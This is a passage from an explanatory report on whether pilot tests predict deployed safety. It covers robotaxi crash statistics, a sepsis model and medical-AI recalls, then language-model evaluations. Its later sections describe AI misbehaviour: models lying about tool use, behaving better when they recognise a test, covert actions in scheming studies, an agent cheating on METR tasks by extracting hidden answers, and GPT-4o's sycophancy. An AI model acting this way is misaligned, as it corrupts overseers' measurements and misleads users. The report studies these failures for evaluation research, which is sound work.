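Supervised testing is also weak evidence about driverless service, because the safety driver helps operate the vehicle. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised vehicles in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but that rate reflects the software and the safety driver together. Waymo tried to separate the two by simulating what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. But according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's 6.1 million supervised miles were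 enough to detect moderate or large differences only in less severe collisions.

### How fast a clean record lets a fleet grow

Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Bishop and colleagues have a more modest goal. They use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much longer a fleet can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a limit that the regulator or company has accepted.

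1. The decision-maker chooses an acceptable chance of any accident in the next period, such as 5 percent.
2. An assessor estimates P, the probability that the driving system has no dangerous faults, from evidence such as checks on a simple safety monitor.
3. The fleet completes an amount of operation T, measured in vehicle-months for example, without an accident. If a faulty system would cause accidents at a rate r, the chance that the fleet completes a further k × T without one is

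chance of no accident = [P + (1 − P) × exp(−r(k + 1)T)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × exp(−rT)]

4. Nobody knows r, so the assessor uses the value that makes this chance lowest. A very high r would probably have caused an accident already, and a very low one would be unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst value lies in between.
5. The largest k that keeps the risk within the accepted limit gives the "confidence horizon", k × T, which is how much further the fleet may run.

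If P is 92 percent and the accepted risk is 5 percent, k is about 5. A fleet of constant size that has run for one year without an accident can therefore run for five more. A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time is

horizon = (√(k + 1) − 1) × time since production began

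For k = 5 this is 1.45 times the period so far, or about 17 months after the first year.

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Horizon after one clean year, constant fleet | Horizon after one clean year, steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.4 months | About 1 month |
| 82 percent | 1 year | 5 months |
| 90 percent | 3 years | 1 year |
| 92 percent | 5 years | 1.45 years |
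| 95 percent | 100 years | 9 years |

In the last row the prior confidence already equals the confidence the decision-maker wants, so the clean year adds almost nothing.

In one example, Bishop and colleagues consider test cars on public roads. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10 percent risk of an accident, which gives k = 3. One car runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, a total of 13 vehicle-months. If no accident has happened, the fleet may run for another three times that, or 39 vehicle-months, which would take nine cars 4.3 months.

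The example holds only for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or 1 million kilometres at 10,000 kilometres a month per car. Over that distance, even a car that just meets the stated rate has a 1 percent chance of an accident, so the assessor can treat it as faultless. In the first month, the assessor must also rely entirely on the prior, because no record exists yet. If the 20 percent doubt is justified, the car could be dangerous enough to crash in that month.

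A sudden rise in production shortens the horizon. In another example, with k = 5, a company pilots five industrial vehicles for two years. The horizon would be ten years if the fleet stayed the same size, but adding ten vehicles a month reduces it to ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

Like the zero-failure bound, the method assumes that nothing important changes, so accident-free driving in summer is not evidence of safety in winter. A single accident also reduces the confidence it provides to zero. That is reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming for a car that should have fewer than one in 100 million. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for vehicles in mines and factories,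 and for road cars only in the early period.

### The argument for starting before the evidence is complete

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that the first driverless cars will unavoidably be deployed without a record of driverless operation. Developers can remove the uncertainty about a car's safety only by operating it widely, but while that uncertainty is large, they cannot show with confidence that wide operation is safe.

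In their illustration, a developer has 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of road data used to build the simulation, and 10 million miles of test driving without an incident. A dangerous situation that arises once in 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the road data. If there are a hundred situations that rare, about 37 will be missing from the data, and the fleet will meet one of those 37 roughly every 2.7 million miles. More simulation may not help, because the engineers built the simulation from the same data.

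Koopman and Wagner would allow deployment when the expected level of safety is acceptable, even if the error range includes unacceptable levels. In return, the developer must test as much as is practicable, follow established engineering standards, and monitor near misses as well as crashes once the cars are in service. It also needs a safety culture in which nobody lowers the initial standard because a later update could fix the problem.

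Supporters of early deployment add that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Koopman and Wagner point out that this study assumes everyone knows on the first day how safe the cars are. If the cars prove less safe than human drivers, releasing them early increases deaths.

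The weakness of their own proposal is that it relies on the developer. A regulator cannot easily measure safety culture, and learns about many near misses only if the company reports them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that an independent body test the cars first. It would simulate traffic in which dangerous encounters are far more common than on real roads, then adjust the crash rate to account for the difference. This could reduce the initial uncertainty, but only if the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones.

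### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates. In the first million miles, its cars had two collisions that a human driver would typically report to the police (Waymo, 2023). With only two events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles. People driving in Waymo's cities have about four such collisions over the same distance, so the early record was too short to show whether the cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

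Later studies cover enough driving to give an answer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the peer-reviewed studies at 7.1 and 56.7 million miles, both written by Waymo researchers. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gives the company's figures at about 22 million miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the larger one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, produced the most independent analysis, which ConsumerAffairs reports in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The last three rows come from Waymo's safety page and an update by Waymo (2026).

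| Driverless miles | Who did the analysis | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | Swiss Re with Waymo | 76 percent fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims |
| 7.1 million | Waymo | 80 percent fewer injury crashes, 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes |
| About 22 million | Waymo | 73 percent fewer injury crashes, 48 percent fewer police-reported crashes |
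| 25.3 million | Swiss Re with Waymo | 88 percent fewer property-damage claims, 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims |
| About 50 million (2021–2024) | IIHS | 81 percent fewer injury crashes, 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes |
| 56.7 million | Waymo | 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians |
| 170.7 million (to December 2025) | Waymo | 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 92 percent fewer with serious injury or death |
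| 220 million (to March 2026) | Waymo | 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 94 percent fewer with serious injury or death |
| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | Waymo | 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 95 percent fewer with serious injury or death |

Waymo's latest counts imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 79 to 85 percent for the first reduction and 85 to 99 percent for the second. These intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the estimates for human drivers.

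The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver ran into a Waymo car.

The human benchmark comes from police records in the same counties, excludes freeways, and is weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo's analysts also raise the injury benchmark because drivers fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report every one it knows of. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82.

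Like RAND's benchmark, this one includes drunk drivers, which makes it easier to beat. Swiss Re's larger study partly addresses another objection, that Waymo's cars are newer. It found that Waymo still had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims when compared with recent models. Road type also complicates the comparison, because crashes at lower speeds are less severe whoever is driving. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

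### New cities and freeways

Waymo's early injury rate predicted the later one well. The rate was 80 percent below the human benchmark at 7.1 million miles and 82 percent below it at 271.3 million, although the analysts refined the benchmark in between. Cumulative figures can hide a recent worsening, so a better check is to subtract the December 2025 totals from the June 2026 totals, which include Atlanta for the first time. The difference is about 61 injury crashes in 100.6 million miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 through December. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed rose slightly, from 0.28 to about 0.32 per million miles.

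The count of crashes with serious injury or death stayed at three, though human drivers would have had about 20 more over the added distance. The count may omit some recent cases, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report.

Results also held in most cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's percentage reductions therefore differ between cities mostly because human drivers' crash rates do. IIHS found less consistent results for all police-reportable crashes, with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles and had not yet opened its full service. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer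 injury crashes than the human benchmark.

Waymo's expansion is the clearest case so far of a pilot record that predicted commercial performance. The record concerns frequent events, and many conditions stayed similar as the fleet grew, with the same company operating the cars, mostly on city streets without appreciable snow. There is also a selection effect, because only a company with a good early record gets to expand. In the San Francisco data for *Initial Indications of Safety* (2024), Cruise's driverless cars already had a higher crash rate than Waymo's.

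Freeways are a larger change, and the published comparisons exclude them because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. An Arizona newspaper report, *Data*, found no federal record of a Waymo crash related to freeway construction in Phoenix. Waymo therefore seems to have responded to warning signs by going back a stage, without waiting for injuries, as Koopman and Wagner recommend.

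### Whether fatal crashes can be compared

Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. This death belongs in the record because Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With even one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national human rate of 1.09. Waymo's true death rate could therefore be far below the human rate or somewhat above it.

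Waymo does not report a separate comparison for deaths because its mileage is too low for statistical significance. Its researchers have instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, but Waymo ran the simulation itself and used only crashes that human drivers caused, so the result would not include new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

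### Failures that appeared with wider use

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Its software had classified the impact as a side collision and did not detect where she was. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, stating that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change the software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

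A crash rate would not have predicted this failure, which occurred only after an unusual sequence of events. But every Cruise car ran the same software, so one incident showed that the whole fleet could behave this way. The suspension also shows how much staged permits depend on honest reporting, because the DMV had to judge the remaining risk from what Cruise disclosed.

Waymo's trouble with school buses came to light more gradually. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin recorded about 20 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus, and federal regulators opened an investigation. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. The district reported further violations after the company's first fix. Nobody was hurt, so the cases did not affect the injury rate, and cameras on the buses exposed the pattern. The relevant measure is the number of failures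 per encounter with a stopped bus, because millions of miles driven at night or in the summer holidays include hardly any encounters.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights over a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic until the company suspended service. Waymo explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. A pilot with a few dozen cars might not have caused a backlog in the same power cut. An earlier warning came in August 2023, when about ten Cruise cars stopped together in San Francisco, which Cruise blamed on phone networks that a music festival had overloaded.

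A worn brake or broken sensor affects one car, while a software fault is present in every car. The fault usually causes trouble only when a car meets the situation that triggers it, so the failures are spread over weeks and analysts can count them per million miles. In a power cut, hundreds of cars can fail together because they meet the same situation within an hour and depend on the same remote staff. Running more cars does not provide more evidence about how often such common-cause failures will happen. If a fleet runs in a city for two years without a citywide stoppage, the zero-failure bound supports only a claim of fewer than 1.5 stoppages a year, whether the fleet has ten cars or a thousand.

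### Software updates

Waymo's totals combine results from many versions of its software. The company defends this as normal practice in road-safety research, and notes that dividing the miles by version would leave too few miles for each one. The totals show how the service has performed so far. They apply to the next version only if it is at least as safe as the earlier ones, which Waymo tries to establish before each release with simulation, tests and a written safety case.

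A longer record from before a change in software or operating conditions cannot fully make up for doubt about the change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80 percent confidence in a vehicle and 90 percent confidence that its new operating conditions are no worse than the old ones. After 200 driving scenarios without failure in the new conditions, confidence in the vehicle is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to only 89.9 percent, and an even longer record from those conditions would add very little.

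A large fleet partly makes up for this by testing each version quickly. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every month. At its pace in early 2026, each version would drive about 17 million miles and have about 11 injury crashes. A version that doubled the injury rate would have about 23, which analysts could notice within the month. But if that version also doubled the rate of crashes causing serious injury or death, there would still be a 69 percent chance that no such crash occurred that month.

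## How well tests of AI systems predict their performance in use

Few AI systems have failure counts like the crash reports for robotaxis, so their developers and customers rely mostly on tests from before release. Some studies measure how well a test predicts performance by comparing the same figure before release and in use. Others only report that a system failed after doing well in tests. These reports show that tests can mislead, but not how often, because people rarely write up releases that went as expected.

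Hospitals offer some of the clearest comparisons, because they can score a model on their own patients with the measure its developer used.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect.

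Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients in Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays.

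Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. Those codes are a poor guide to when a patient became ill, and a warning is useful only if it comes early. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its high scores may have gone to patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

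Outside studies of the first version of the Epic sepsis model found values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7 percent of cases and gave a median warning of zero minutes.

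Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can also tune it on its own past patients' records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had started using the new version.

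| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60 percent of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 percent | 30 percent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 percent | 15 percent |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25 percent | 10 percent |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 percent | 20 percent |

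This time the developer's figures predicted performance in use fairly well, though at two sites they were too low. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84, so easier patients cannot explain the whole improvement. But Epic had changed the definition of sepsis, the type of model and the tuning at the same time, so we can't tell from this comparison which change made its figures more reliable.

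A good AUROC also leaves out much that a hospital needs to know. An alert threshold of 14 caught 60 percent of cases in Michigan, but Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's alert settings. These figures exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Such patients made up 30 percent of all cases in Michigan, so the threshold there caught only about 42 percent of the total. Wong and colleagues also checked whether each 15-minute score predicted sepsis within the next four hours. On that measure, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have to check 24 to 69 warnings to find one case.

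### Recalls of medical AI

Recall records cover many more products, but they give less direct evidence of whether tests predict performance in use. The FDA clears nearly all AI medical devices through its 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to test the device on patients first.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) had a total of 182 recalls, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of those recalls, 43.4 percent came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

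That share is partly due to many of the devices being too new to have had a late recall. Even after correcting for this, recalls are most common in the first year. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4 percent of devices are recalled in that year, another 3.1 percent over the next two years, and 1.7 percent over the two years after that.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. Recalls differed even more by ownership, with publicly traded companies making 53 percent of the devices but accounting for 92 percent of the recalls. These companies may sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault, and the analysis did not adjust for sales.

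A 2026 update, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues), weakens the evidence linking clinical validation to fewer recalls. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for those with one. But devices that combine software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone (12.1 percent compared with 2.1 percent). After adjusting for this and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated a typical device's risk of recall in the first year at 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one. The intervals around both estimates are wide and overlap almost completely.

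The two studies use much the same list of devices, so the second is more a reanalysis than an independent confirmation. Neither compares a device's test score with its score in use. They suggest that makers who skip clinical studies have more trouble later, perhaps because those makers are also less careful in other ways. There is even less evidence on whether the devices help patients. An August 2026 article is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

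### Rare failures in language models

Language models handle far more tasks in use than in any test. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in a million tasks. The chance that a test of 100,000 tasks contains no such error is exp(−0.1), or about 90 percent. If users give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will make the error about 100 times a day. By the zero-failure bound, passing the test without an error supports only the claim that the error occurs less than once in about 33,000 tasks, which would allow up to about 3,000 errors a day.

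*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from a small test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once, and a single refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Their forecast takes five steps.

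1. Testers draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. They estimate the elicitation probability of each query. They can collect many answers to it, or calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence.
3. They keep the ten highest values. In a sample of 1,000, the highest represents the riskiest query in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents the riskiest in 100.
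4. They fit a curve to these ten values:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in n, and the fit supplies the constants C and k.

5. They extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose the probability p of eliciting a harmful answer is one in a million for the riskiest query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, p will be about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. The testers could therefore warn that a harmful answer was coming, even though they had probably seen none in their sample.

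To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each one, had a model write 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions for making it. They made forecasts from small samples of the queries and compared them with results from the remaining queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the predicted highest probabilities were within a factor of ten of the true value.

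Across all sample sizes and models, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). The other 28 percent must therefore have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large factor often meant a small absolute difference. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

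In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues collected whole answers and checked them for a key word. They forecast whether any query would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and were right 75 percent of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-protective actions under different instructions, but they tested this only with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to those may not match what it does when it can act freely.

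This design measures how well a test predicts results on a larger batch of the same kind of artificial queries, rather than in actual use. It assumes that the mix of queries stays the same, that attackers do not learn from failed attempts, and that the ten highest values lie far enough into the tail for the curve to hold. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most about a thousandfold. They expect the curve to continue to billions of queries, but the early improvement in Soviet rockets did not continue at the same rate.

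### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, the researchers took recent conversations between users and an existing model, deleted the old model's last response and had the new model write its own. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new responses. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

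The results for GPT-5.4, the last of the four, include some close forecasts and some bad misses. The rates below are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Rate of the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
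| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. The error was much larger for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. That forecast was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong.

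The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted seven correctly.

On average, the replay scored no better than a guess that every GPT-5.4 rate would equal the previous model's, and it beat that guess in only 11 of 20 categories. Williams and colleagues stress that the replay won in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and a guess of no change is bound to do worst where they do. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates is also less impressive than it looks. A guess of no change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds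 of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

OpenAI's team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release, then improved the method and replaced the forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. OpenAI's post is therefore only partly right to describe the forecasts as registered in advance.

The largest errors came mainly from the test set-up. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the rates should have matched, but some differed greatly because the replay did not reproduce the real service closely enough. With a perfect reproduction, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a test set-up more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

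Agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, are harder to replay. A single coding job can involve hundreds of actions whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues gave another model access to the original files and records and had it imitate those results. A model trying to tell the imitation from the real results picked the wrong one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A good forecast requires realistic conversations, but this check did not compare a forecast with how a newly released agent behaved.

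Even a perfect replay would have two weaknesses. The same grader counts misbehaviour before and after release, so if it overlooks a certain kind of deception, both figures will be too low but will still agree. OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Like Waymo's mileage, the replay provides useful evidence about frequent failures but almost none about rare, catastrophic ones.

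Outsiders can use public data to make a rougher forecast. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. An auditor could use this method to check a developer's claims, at least for ordinary chat.

### When the model recognises the test

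Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to identify the tests. It labelled 99 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

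There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one experimental training run, the share of test responses in which the model's written reasoning identified the task as a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The researchers also altered such reasoning and found that the model took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, when it treated a task as a test, and more when it treated the task as real.

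The same researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. Some of that improvement may have occurred because the model got better at recognizing tests, not because it behaved better, and it is impossible to tell how much from the test results alone.

A short calculation shows how large the effect could be. The failure rate in any setting is

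failure rate = s × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

where s is the share of tasks that the model takes for tests. Suppose that it fails in 0.1 percent of the tasks it takes for tests and in 2 percent of the others. If s is 99 percent in testing and 5 percent in use, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.12 percent, while users will experience 1.9 percent, 16 times as much. Running more tests will give the testers a narrower confidence interval around the wrong figure.

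An AI model may respond to the fact that it is being tested, which makes testing itself one of its operating conditions. A reactor's fuel and pumps respond to heat and pressure, not to the purpose of the experiment. A test reactor may have better operators or milder conditions than a commercial one, which is also how the gap in military tests arises, but engineers can list those differences and remove them. A machine can be built to react to testing, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model may learn to treat tests differently during training without anyone intending it.

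The size of the problem is uncertain, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, and its written reasoning may leave out what influences its behaviour. Replays of ordinary conversations help with everyday misbehaviour but much less with the most serious risks, because those conversations seldom give a model the opportunity to do great harm. Testers have to construct situations that do, and models recognise constructed situations most easily.

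### Scoring rules and repeated runs

How testers count failures can change a result as much as the model's behaviour does. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its 50 percent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more of these tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

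| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

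The best way to score cheating depends on what the test is meant to predict. A customer who needs working software should count it as failure, because a program that only passes the checks is useless. But that rule could understate the model's ability to do dangerous work if it tried, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR did not compare its figures with the model's performance in use, so they do not test either prediction.

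METR draws a cautious kind of comfort from the cheating. It was open enough for people to notice, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Salako and Zhao reached a similar conclusion mathematically, when they showed that a very long run of successes can lower an assessor's confidence. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

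An average success rate can also hide how much an agent's behavior varies when it repeats a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes several measures of consistency under identical conditions: whether the agent succeeds or fails each time, whether it takes similar steps, and whether its costs stay similar. An agent is harder to audit when its steps vary and harder to budget for when its costs vary.

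Suppose two agents each score 80 percent on a test of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second has an 80 percent chance of completing any task. If a user runs every task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80 percent of tasks, but the second does so on only 33 percent.

The second agent is still the better choice for a user who can check each result and try again, because it will almost certainly succeed within five attempts. Retrying never helps the first agent with the 20 tasks it cannot do. Developers sometimes run several copies of a model as a safeguard, but copies that all fail on the same tasks add no protection. Running each test task several times can reveal these repeated failures before release, though it does not show whether the test tasks resemble users' tasks.

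### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A system can also score well on a test because of the very fault the test should catch. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before release, the update had done well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

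*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. People often like flattery at first, so the model's flattery probably raised its score in the user trial. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update.

This single failure is not enough to estimate how often a well-tested update goes wrong. To do that, OpenAI would have to compare the trial results of all its updates, including the uneventful ones, with sycophancy measured after each release.

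## How staged release of AI differs from licensed scale-up

A developer who releases a model in stages has a chance to catch a fault such as GPT-4o's flattery while the model has few users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed systems, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A safety review precedes each move to the next stage. The sequence resembles a reactor's climb to full power, except that OpenAI conducts the reviews itself.

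### The release of GPT-6 Astra

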